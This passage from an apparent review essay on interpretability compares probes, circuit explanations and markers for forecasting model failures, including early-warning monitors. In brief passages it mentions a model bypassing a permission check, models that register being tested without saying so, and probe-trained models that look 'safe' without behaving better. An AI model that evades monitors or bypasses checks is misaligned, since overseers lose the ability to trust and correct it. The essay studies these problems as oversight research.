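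Training a model on earlier results worked better than giving an agent tools. After training on roughly 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict Qwen's behaviour equally well from the same kind of data, so Qwen's success apparently didn't depend on special access to its own workings.

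### What this means for system cards

Anthropic often uses tools like these in its system cards, the safety testing reports it publishes with new models. For example, a system card might report that a model that bypassed a permission check considered the bypass legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it believed that doing so was wrong. That is a causal claim, and they recommend treating such claims as only suggestive if the evidence comes from reading activations.

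They also recommend saying which conclusions a reader could have drawn from the transcript alone. Most case studies in system cards don't include that comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

A small study by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that a capable model can often propose the right hypothesis about a puzzling behaviour without seeing any activations. This weakens a common defense of interpretability tools, which is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test in other ways. The researchers examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, both models named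 the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

CHIVE is more realistic than a test with planted quirks because the behaviour arose naturally in everyday conversations. But anyone who can run the model can also run the edited prompt. A full investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the AI investigator and judge, plus the cost of running the target model. System cards use interpretability for questions that no edited prompt can settle, such as whether a model internally represented a situation as a possible test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues say more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations, though they don't find the failure on simple cases encouraging. The test also leaves out rare behaviour, which is often what safety testers worry about most.

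### A probe that beat the transcript

Activations can contain useful information that is hard to get from the text. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open models that write out their reasoning before answering, and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. They scored predictors by F1, which combines the share of safe answers a predictor finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are right. The maximum is 100. For one 7-billion-parameter model, a linear probe on the activations scored 69 to 74 on three sets of requests, while the best text-based method scored 52 to 65.

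The probe's lead was smaller for two other models, and on a second measure a text classifier matched or beat it. The probe was also trained on labeled examples of the one outcome it predicted, an advantage the tools in CHIVE lacked. Those tools had to provide useful information about behaviour that nobody had described in advance.

Chan and colleagues found that after the model had written 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe. An operator could use such a prediction to stop the model before it produced a harmful answer.

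### Detection and early warning

Suppose a language model writes normally for 1,000 tokens, then repeats the same paragraph until it reaches a limit of 4,096 tokens. A monitor that examines the finished response can classify it as a failure. One that raises an alarm at token 1,100 detects the failure under way, in time to avoid most of the wasted computation. Only an alarm before token 1,000 is an early warning, which would let an operator intervene before the repetition starts.

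The usual scores don't distinguish these cases. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for those made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. The model seems to have relied partly on the tests and treatments that worried doctors had already ordered.

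The researchers propose an evaluation protocol called PREWARN, for any failure that starts at an identifiable token. Its first step is to set the monitor's alarm threshold on separate validation data. For repetitive text, they chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy responses raise an alarm. They then run the monitor on test responses with that threshold fixed, and compare each response's first alarm, at token $\alpha_r$, with the start of its failure, at token $o_r$. The main score is

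$$\text{early-warning rate} = \frac{\text{number of failing responses with } \alpha_r < o_r}{\text{number of failing responses with any alarm}}.$$

If three responses start to repeat at token 1,000 and their first alarms come at tokens 800, 950 and 1,100, the early-warning rate is 2/3. The median alarm comes 50 tokens before the failure. A monitor that fires at random will sometimes fire early, so PREWARN also computes the early-warning rate for random alarms with the same limit on false alarms.

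### Repetitive text in three models

De Negri and colleagues applied the protocol to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts on subjects such as mathematics and programming. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where any repetition began, and people checked its labels on the test data. In the main test, 3% to 9% of responses ended in a loop.

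The simplest baseline uses only response length, raising an alarm at the last token of any response that reaches the 4,096-token limit. All the failing responses reach the limit, because the researchers counted a loop as a failure only if it continued to the end. Few healthy responses reach it, so the rule classifies responses almost perfectly, but its alarm always comes too late to serve as a warning. The table compares this baseline with a linear probe on each model's activations.

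| | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, length rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| AUROC, linear probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| Early-warning rate, length rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Early-warning rate, best other simple rule | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Early-warning rate, linear probe | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Median first alarm of the probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

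The length rule has a higher AUROC than the probe on two of the three models. The probe has a clearly higher early-warning rate on Apertus and Llama, where it warned of most loops. On Mistral, it usually fired after the loop had begun, so it is mainly useful there for detecting loops rather than predicting them. The other simple rules, which measure how repetitive the text already is or how confident the model is in its next token, did barely better than random alarms. This is expected, since repetition can't be measured until the text starts repeating.

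AUROC misses these differences because it uses only the highest score in each response, wherever it occurs. The researchers demonstrated this by altering a probe's scores in two ways. When they shuffled the scores within each response, about 95% of first alarms came early. When they kept only the highest score, which usually lay deep inside the loop, 1% to 2% came early. The AUROC was the same in both cases.

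This affects which monitor a developer would choose. The researchers also trained probes together with small adapters in the layers below, which requires a second run through part of the network. On Apertus, a developer choosing among the probes at one layer by AUROC would have rejected a probe trained with adapters for one that flagged less than a third as many of the 256 tokens before a loop. The adapters helped less than this difference suggests, because most of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm. The early-warning rate at that layer rose only from 0.66 to 0.70.

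The probes may also partly track response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after the point where a typical healthy response has ended, so a token's position alone helps predict the risk of a loop. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this, but none of their baselines flags a response once it passes a set length below the limit. Such a baseline would show how much of the warning comes from length alone.

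Of the three tests, PREWARN most closely resembles deployment, because the failures occurred naturally and at their natural frequency, and the researchers fixed the threshold in advance. Among 1,000 Apertus responses, about 32 would loop. The probe would flag all of them, 21 before the loop started, and would also flag about 54 healthy responses. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Regenerating a healthy response would do little harm, but cutting it off could annoy a user. The researchers haven't yet tested any intervention.

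Early warning also generalized less well than detection. On programming and medical prompts from two sources not used in training, the probes for Llama and Mistral still flagged almost every loop, but their early-warning rates dropped to 0.20 and 0.12, and the median alarm came after the loop had started. A developer who measured only detection would have missed this drop.

### Choosing the baseline and the moment

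A fair baseline should have the same information as the tool and get as much effort, and it must produce its answer by the time someone needs to act. The length rule is a good way to count how many past responses got stuck, but it can't help prevent a response from getting stuck. Running edited versions of a prompt is the best way to learn what caused an odd answer, but it takes dozens of extra responses, which is too slow for a monitor that has to act while the model is writing.

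The linear probes that did well all needed labeled examples of what they were meant to detect. A developer with such examples can train a probe with little compute and should expect it to work better than SAE features. For a behavior that nobody has labeled, the evidence from CHIVE favors starting by reading the transcript and testing a few edited prompts.

Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation scores answers after the model has finished them. This is early enough to keep a wrong answer from reaching a user, but too late when an AI agent's output has already deleted a file.

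## The general arguments for each approach

Besides comparing particular tools with simple baselines on particular tasks, researchers give general arguments for why markers or mechanisms should forecast failures better. Many of these arguments come from neuroscience, where researchers have long had the same dispute about whether to start with behaviour or with individual cells.

### Where the contrast comes from

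Early top-down work on neural networks usually began with a human concept and searched for the parts of the network that represented it. Bottom-up researchers worried that people who work this way find what they expect. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed studying models "without a priori theories" (quoted in Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*). Researchers would divide a network into the smallest possible elements, observe and disturb each one, and work upward until they could explain what the network does.

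Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, described two views in neuroscience. On the Sherringtonian view, thinking results from connections between individual cells, and on the Hopfieldian view it results from patterns of activity across populations of cells. They thought mechanistic interpretability resembled the first view, and argued for starting from the second because they thought it would scale better to complex behaviour.

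In the basic method, researchers study honesty by giving a model one task that requires it and a matching reference task that doesn't. They record the model's activations and fit a linear model to find the direction that tracks honesty. They can then monitor that direction or push the activations along it. Zou and colleagues report that increasing honesty this way improved accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Persona vectors are a later tool of the same kind.

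Zou and colleagues also doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This is evidence against explanations in which every part is essential, but it doesn't rule out circuits with backup parts. The two views are also compatible. In Claude's line-breaking mechanism, the character count is a pattern across many neurons, and particular attention heads build and use it.

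Chou and colleagues use "top-down" in a different sense from Zou and colleagues, who need a concept to look for. Finding a geometric marker requires only a record of which networks did well on new data, so a researcher can find a useful marker without knowing what it represents.

Vilas and colleagues replied to both camps that researchers must make assumptions whether they work from the top down or the bottom up. A bottom-up researcher still has to choose which components to examine, how to disturb them and which behaviour counts as a response. For example, many researchers assumed that neurons were the right unit until evidence that networks spread concepts across neurons led them to study directions in activation space instead. Similarly, neuroscientists expected maps of the brain's connections to lead to explanations of mental abilities, but the mapping projects fell short, partly because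 a brain circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one ability.

Vilas and colleagues recommend studying a system at several levels at once: what it does, which steps it takes, and which parts carry out those steps. Neuroscientists had long known which brain areas help process speech, but they understood those areas better only after working out what steps the task requires. Gurnee and colleagues' first attempt to find the line-breaking mechanism failed partly for a similar reason. Markers also depend on assumptions, because a screen of 18 candidates can only find markers among those 18.

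### Complexity and coarse models

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the best-known recent case against reverse-engineering in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If a model could be compressed that much, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large one in the first place. Any short explanation will leave out rare cases, which include many of the dangerous failures.

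This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a much weaker one against explanations of single behaviours. Gao and colleagues found a bracket-counting circuit that can be described in one sentence, and they used it to correctly predict errors on unusual inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that explanations can omit the rare cases. The GPT-2 circuits, for example, reproduced the right answers but few of the errors. However, a marker compresses a network even further, to one number, and contains no information about which inputs are the rare cases.

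Supporters of biomarker-style measurements also point out that meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. But weather models calculate how air and moisture move, so they still describe mechanisms, at a coarser scale. The analogy therefore supports choosing the right level of detail more than it supports relying on correlations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott back up the argument with the field's track record. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components involved in a particular task. The components' performance declined when the format of the task changed slightly. In another, from 2021, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT had a clear common theme, which vanished when researchers used a different set of texts. (Vilas and colleagues cite what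 appears to be the same study as a warning about *top-down* research, so the two labels are fairly loose.)

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That conclusion was more defensible in May 2025 than it is now, because the successful forecasts by Gao and colleagues and by Gurnee and colleagues came later. Hendrycks also helped to develop representation engineering, the alternative he and Hiscott recommend. They credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack, but give no example of it forecasting a failure on unfamiliar data.

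*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum essay, suggests that advanced AI systems will be computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can predict exactly what they will do, so the only way to find out is to let them run. A coarse model can still make reliable predictions of limited scope. For example, the ideal gas law relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature without describing any single molecule.

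A commenter on the essay replied that detailed knowledge can support coarse predictions. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it searches for good moves can predict that it will win. Detailed knowledge can also help researchers choose which of countless inputs to try, which is hard even though running a network on any one input is easy. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, tried "@@" because of what they had learned about the counting heads in Claude.

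The essay's argument that coarse models can predict reliably also applies only to models based on "decently correct first principles", and most markers are not. Chou and colleagues had a theory of how geometry relates to separating the original classes, but they relied on experiments to find which way effective dimension correlates with transfer. The pattern they found then failed to hold for corrupted pictures.

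### Many explanations can fit one behaviour

Another objection to reverse-engineering is that the usual tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine every possibility. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on the XOR task (is exactly one of two inputs "yes"?). There are many ways to compute this from simpler logical steps, such as

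$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b)$$

or

$$(a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a).$$

To find circuits, the researchers listed the possible subnetworks, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they then listed every way of assigning logical steps to its neurons that matched the activations. They found 85 circuits and 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

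They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for its variables, as Huang and colleagues did with the price task. They tried only two algorithms, and both fit the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Counting each place where an algorithm fit as a separate solution, they found 159.

The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

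Some of these circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters, so the counts probably overstate how much the explanations differ. The difference between the two algorithms with perfect IIA is harder to dismiss, because they have different intermediate steps.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and their search penalized reusing connections that an earlier search had selected. This produced two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each got every answer right. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. However, the search adjusts which connections it keeps until the subnetwork answers correctly with the rest of the network switched off, so it may assemble routes to the answer that the whole network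 doesn't normally use.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model must first identify the main character, Simba. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, the model preferred "Simba". This worked in 28 of 32 tests with questions of this kind, and never with random neurons.

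Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 successful tests, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz noticed this pattern only after looking at some of the data.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a standard check, switching neurons off, can wrongly suggest that they help recall a fact. In a smaller model, switching off 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about *other* capitals also had almost no effect, so they seem to supply a nearly constant signal that has little to do with the city.

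For forecasting, whether rival explanations predict the same answers on new inputs matters more than whether an explanation is unique. A forecaster can use any of them if they agree, but if they disagree, the inputs on which they differ are the ones to test, just as ")(" separates the counting rule from the nesting rule. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants prediction or control may not need a unique explanation, but they did not check whether their explanations would disagree outside the XOR task. Markers are similarly ambiguous, since several combinations of them did about equally well at choosing between versions of ImageNet networks.

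### Evidence from many networks

Markers are easier to validate than circuit-level explanations. Computing one takes little effort, so a researcher can check it on hundreds of networks and count how often it is wrong, while someone who has spent weeks on one circuit has a single case. But finding a marker in the first place can take much more effort. To find effective dimension, Chou and colleagues trained dozens of networks for each architecture, which nobody could afford to do with a leading language model. Testing a marker on many networks also doesn't guarantee that it is reliable. Dziugaite and colleagues found that every measure they tested failed completely in at least one setting.

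Mechanistic findings would need less separate validation if they carried over from one network to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways this could happen. Two models might have attention heads that do the same job, and those heads might also appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same layer or connect to the same kinds of component.

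Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random seeds each. In nearly all the models, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The heads' locations varied much more. So a researcher could fairly safely predict that another Pythia model will develop such a head, but not which head it will be. This is a favorable case for prediction, because attending to the previous token is simple and useful to any language model, and all the models had the same training data. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

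An explanation may not even carry over to other inputs in the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) warns that the circuit researchers find can change with the data they use and with small changes to the threshold for including a component. In Yavuz's experiments, rewording the question barely changed how the subsets of neurons ranked in importance, but the 12 neurons chosen for one question had little effect on unrelated questions. An explanation found in one setting is therefore a good hypothesis about a similar setting, but researchers still have to test it there.

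### Changed training and new kinds of failure

A common argument for reverse-engineering is that a correlation may break when developers change how they train networks, as has already happened. Weighted alpha stopped ranking ResNets reliably once training recipes changed, and switching the optimizer alone reversed the relation between test accuracy and transfer in VGG-19.

Knowing the mechanism lets a researcher check whether a new network still contains it. But the check takes work, and a causal test on familiar data can miss effects that appear only on new data, as happened with the bracket networks. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under distribution shift as a limitation of mechanistic methods in general, though they also hope these methods will help correct the same problem in networks.

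A related argument is that markers can't warn of a new kind of failure, because researchers need examples of past failures to find a marker. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how understanding a mechanism could provide such a warning. Suppose nobody has noticed gender bias in machine translation, and every doctor in the training data is male. A researcher might discover that the model's representations of "doctor" and "male" are entangled, and write test sentences about female doctors before anyone has reported an error.

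The example is hypothetical, but researchers did predict two real failures before seeing them: the bracket in a comment and the "@@" illusion. In both cases, they had first chosen a narrow task to study, so they would not have noticed a problem elsewhere. The argument also doesn't hold for all markers. The toxic persona feature, for example, responded to training on cheating, which Wang and colleagues had not used to find it. A marker can warn of a new failure if that failure has something in common with the old ones, but nobody can know beforehand whether it will.

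### Repairs and misleading readings

An engineer who knows the mechanism behind a failure should also know what to repair. Yona and colleagues used a mechanism to design a small fix for the repeated-word problem, and the fix hardly changed the models' other scores. By contrast, an engineer can't tell from high effective dimension what to change, and the heart drugs showed that simply moving a marker in the right direction can be dangerous.

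Still, finding the part responsible for a behaviour isn't always enough. Vilas and colleagues cite a study of how GPT models recall facts, in which researchers located the layers that carry a fact but couldn't use those locations to work out where to edit it effectively. They suggest that the explanation was incomplete because it identified the layers but not the steps carried out there. Lee and colleagues describe an SAE feature for refusing requests that was found using chat conversations and did not work on ordinary web text. Engineers can also fix a problem with much less detailed knowledge. Iofinova and colleagues improved transfer by turning off label smoothing and retraining the networks, without identifying a circuit.

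Perhaps the most worrying possibility is that a capable model could get a reassuring score without being safe. Training against fixed probes produced a simple version of this, in which the activations looked "safe" but behaviour improved little. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training rewards whatever improves the score.

A model would be less likely to pass a check by accident if the check relied on a complete explanation of how the model reaches its answers, because that explanation would have to cover the harmful answers too. But no one has such an explanation for a large model, and a monitor based on a few features from a circuit could fail in the same way as a probe. Updating the probes during training worked much better than keeping them fixed, which supports renewing and rechecking markers more than abandoning them.

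### Where researchers and companies stand

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from full reverse-engineering. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they would instead work on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe, and measure their progress by experiment. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported this with work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognizes that it is being tested, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably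 dead".

Some researchers think this approach is shortsighted. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, work that produces understanding without improving a score will disappear. The line-breaking study partly supports this objection, because it produced one of the most specific forecasts so far even though misplaced line breaks matter little in practice. But without simple baselines, researchers would have had much more trouble noticing that SAE probes added almost nothing.

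Anthropic stayed more optimistic about ambitious work for longer. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that an "MRI for AI" might be possible within five to ten years. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the priorities of the company's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction.

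Looking inside models has become more urgent for the reasons Lindsey gives, even if full reverse-engineering has lost priority. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what it writes may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models misbehaved in past incidents, and wants to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

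Two recent projects are examples of such work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions of activations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to represent that it was being tested but did not mention it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons as detectors of harmful text. These detectors require no training, but they usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons were more useful for finding hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it. The approaches overlap here because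 the researchers treat a small internal part as a marker without working out a full circuit.

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed that interpretability should become a way of evaluating models alongside ordinary tests. They require its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, none of which clearly meets all three standards. They rate linear probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive, and SAEs as not reproducible. Circuits aren't among the four families, so the ratings don't show how well a tested circuit would meet the standards.

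The same standards are useful for judging markers. Lee and colleagues note that a geometric argument is only as predictive as the quantity it specifies. Chou and colleagues committed to two quantities before testing the published ImageNet networks, and the test could have proved them wrong.

### Testing both on the same failures

None of the experiments discussed so far used both a marker and a circuit explanation to forecast the same failures. Huang and colleagues came closest by comparing confidence scores with causal variables on the same wrong answers, but their method checks one variable in a known solution and does not derive the errors from a circuit. Li and colleagues compared attention patterns with training settings, but they used the patterns as markers too.

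The bracket networks of Li and colleagues would suit a direct comparison of the two approaches. One team could search for markers using half of the 270 networks, including their answers to out-of-distribution strings. A second team could reverse-engineer a sample from the other half, seeing only the weights and the answers to in-distribution strings. Both teams would then predict how each network in that sample answers each out-of-distribution string. This would test whether an explanation predicts which strings a network gets wrong, and whether a marker predicts which networks fail most often.

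The work would be feasible but slow. Gao and colleagues needed about one researcher-day per circuit in models built to be easy to interpret, so 20 ordinary networks would probably take one person more than a month. Both teams would also have to do better than simply predicting the rule from the training settings, which already works well on held-out networks.
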